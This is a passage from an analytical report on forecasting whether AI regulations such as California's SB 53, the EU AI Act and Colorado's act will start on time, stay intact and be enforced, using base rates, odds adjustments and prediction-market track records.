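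Only the GDPR's article has met all three tests. Five other laws in the wider sample have failed at least one, and two are still open. The success rate among the decided laws is therefore 1 in 6, or 25 per cent after the correction. Multiplying the three separate estimates (0.60 × 0.56 × 0.33) gives about 11 per cent. This treats the events as unrelated, which they probably are not, because a legislature that reopens a law to change its date can cut its duties in the same bill. A forecaster could reasonably use a figure between 11 and 25 per cent. A frontier bill with an 80 per cent chance of passing would then have roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of passing, starting on time, surviving two years uncut and producing a public case.

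What a law requires may predict whether it starts on time better than its subject does. The three laws in the wider sample that started late all required firms to test or assess their systems in advance. The five that started on time tell firms to disclose something, ban some conduct or give people rights over a decision. However, it is easy to find some feature that separates eight cases after the fact. California's privacy rules, which require risk assessments, and Illinois's frontier act, which requires independent audits from 2028, will be fair tests of the pattern.

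SB 53 fits the pattern only loosely, because it mostly requires what the large developers already did.

### Which way each feature pushes

| Feature | On-time start | Two years intact | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties depend on unfinished standards or rules | Down | Slightly down | Down |
| Governor asks for changes at signing | Down | Down | Unclear |
| Pending lawsuit | Slightly down | Slightly down | Down while it lasts |
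| Change of government | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Public concern about AI | Up | Up | Up |
| Serious incident | Little effect | Up | Up |

The adjustment for unfinished detail is the best supported of these. In the wider sample, New York City's law, the EU's high-risk rules and Illinois's HB 3773 all approached their start dates with details unfinished. Only HB 3773 went ahead on time, which gives an estimated 40 per cent chance that such a law will do so. The EU's general-purpose AI rules also relied on details set outside the law, but their code of practice was ready in July 2025 and they began on time.

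Governors Polis and Hochul each objected to a law's terms while signing it, and both laws were then delayed and narrowed. With no on-time starts in two cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an on-time start in a similar case at 25 per cent.

Forecasters should adjust less for a lawsuit than its headlines suggest, because xAI's suits stopped enforcement only in Colorado, where state leaders had already withdrawn their support for the act. Lowering the odds of enforcement in Colorado once for Polis's objections and again for the suit partly counts the same thing twice.

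Elections can strengthen or weaken regulation. The European Commission that proposed the delay had taken office promising competitiveness and simpler rules, while New York City's new commissioner seems keener on enforcement than his predecessor. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 7 December 2026), which predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard could follow.

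A federal standard could still weaken state frontier laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. SB 53 also has an unusual clause that defers to a federal standard, which one expert quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said "invites preemption". A federal standard could therefore displace California's incident reporting duty without a vote by the state legislature. EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but Congress can.

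Public concern probably protects frontier AI laws more than hiring laws, because few voters follow how a law defines an automated hiring tool. Critics of data centres won primaries in 2026, according to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and legislators who saw this may not want to be seen weakening a safety law.

Serious incidents help enforcement most. After the Hugging Face hack, for example, California served a subpoena on OpenAI. Such incidents can also lead to wider duties. Newsom ordered safety plans after the hack, and Mills expects them to cover reporting of "loss-of-control incidents".

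A forecaster can combine the adjustments by working in odds. Suppose a state passes a frontier law in 2027. The 60 per cent base rate for starting on time gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The governor signs the law but asks for changes, and the forecaster judges such requests to be three times as common among laws that start late, so the odds fall to 0.5. The law mostly requires what developers already do, which she judges to be twice as common among laws that start on time, so the odds rise to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. Had she used two instead of three for the governor's request, the forecast would have been 60 per cent. Her factors are judgements, because eleven laws are too few to estimate them.

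### How published forecasts have done

Published forecasts on AI regulation mostly concern whether laws will pass, and their final scores make them look more accurate than they are. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd gave a 1 per cent chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026, and none passed. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The crowd's forecast scores 0.0001, but it was the last one before the question closed, when almost anyone would have got it right.

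Metaculus has similar results. On *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), forecasters gave a 99 per cent chance that the Act would regulate them, and it did. On *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (Metaculus, 2025), they gave a 0.1 per cent chance that the 2025 budget act would include a long moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had stripped out. Forecasts from months earlier would be a better test of skill.

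Forecasts of delay are rarer and more useful. In mid-2025 Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, thought the most likely outcome was a delay of 12 to 24 months for both the EU's high-risk rules and its general-purpose rules. The high-risk rules were delayed by that much, but the general-purpose rules were not delayed. Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (29 July 2025) said that pressure would probably force the EU to delay or amend the act. This proved correct when the Commission proposed doing so almost four months later, though "delay or amend" covers many possible outcomes.

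The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions and counts 33 of the 69 since 2018 (48 per cent) as hits. It labels seven of the 69 "policy" and scores those as three hits, three partial hits and one miss. It gave partial credit to a prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order targeting state laws, but no such ruling followed, so a strict scorer would call the prediction a miss.

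Prediction market prices on open questions vary with the wording. In March 2026, a Kalshi contract shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* put the chance of a federal law restricting products built on large language models at 32 per cent, with a wide range of restrictions counting. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reports that Polymarket put a federal AI safety bill at 13 per cent on 30 May. At about the same time, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 26 per cent, partly because an executive order would also count.

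The Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38 per cent in November 2025 to 24 per cent in March 2026. The current Congress has only weeks left to pass preemption. Another Manifold market, *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, is at 50 per cent, but only one person has traded on it, so the price is no use as a forecast.

Only one of these markets tests whether a frontier AI law will be enforced. In May 2026 traders on Manifold gave a 63 per cent chance that the EU would take enforcement action against a frontier developer during 2026. The Commission gained its power to investigate and fine such developers only on 2 August (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), which left it five months. Regulators seldom move from new powers to a formal action that quickly. If the year ends without one, the traders' forecast will have a Brier score of 0.40, worse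 than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would receive.

### Signs to watch, earliest first

The earliest signs that a law will be delayed, narrowed or weakly enforced appear before it passes. Texas and California narrowed their rules before adopting them and have not narrowed them since. Colorado passed its 2024 act in four weeks, and the dispute over its contents came afterwards. If a bill is moving quickly despite business objections, or leaves key definitions to an agency, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that it will be enforced on time and as written.

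When a law is signed, the governor's statement is the easiest evidence to get. It is public and dated, and in both Colorado and New York it correctly indicated that the law would change.

The next thing to check is a law's funding, in the fiscal note or the first budget. Funding is a useful guide to how well the law will be enforced, but little help in predicting when it will take effect. Judged by funding, Colorado's replacement act is less likely to be well enforced than the frontier laws of New York and Illinois.

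Officials begin to talk about a start date a year or so beforehand, and their exact words matter to a forecaster. In mid-2025 Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU's AI Office, said that the August 2025 deadline "will stand and be enforced". She also said her colleagues were drafting a package to ease the later deadlines, Bologa reports. The 2025 deadline held and the later ones moved. That July the Commission declined to offer a general grace period "at this stage", in the words of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. A forecaster should have noticed that this wording left room for a later delay.

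Missed drafting deadlines are firmer evidence of a coming delay than officials' remarks. The European standards bodies missed their 31 August 2025 deadline, eleven months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. If the full set of standards does not exist by early 2027, that would be similar evidence that the new date of December 2027 will slip.

Lawsuits tend to come close to the date a law takes effect. xAI sued twelve weeks before Colorado's law was due to start and five days before Minnesota's. The state's response matters more than the filing, because states that oppose an injunction have so far kept their laws in force.

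A law can be delayed even in the last weeks before it takes effect. New York City postponed its law with less than three weeks to go, and the EU's amendment entered into force six days before the old date. Both delays had warning signs, since New York had not finished its rules and the EU's proposal had been public for eight months. If a law has no pending amendment, no unfinished rules and no lawsuit that the state is declining to fight, a forecaster a month from the date can put the chance that it takes effect on time at 90 per cent or more, well above the base rate.

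California's ADMT rules, Colorado's replacement act, Illinois's frontier act and the RAISE Act, on its revised date, are all due to start on 1 January 2027. Colorado's act can start on time even though a court order stops the attorney general from enforcing it. If California's and Colorado's measures both start on time, the wider sample becomes 7 of 10 and its estimate rises from 60 to 67 per cent. If Illinois's act starts on time, the frontier sample becomes 3 of 4 and its estimate is also 67 per cent.

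Enforcement takes longest to judge. Formal requests for documents usually come before a fine, and some become public, as California's subpoena to OpenAI did. The two-year window ends on 2 August 2027 for the EU's general-purpose rules and on 1 January 2028 for SB 53.
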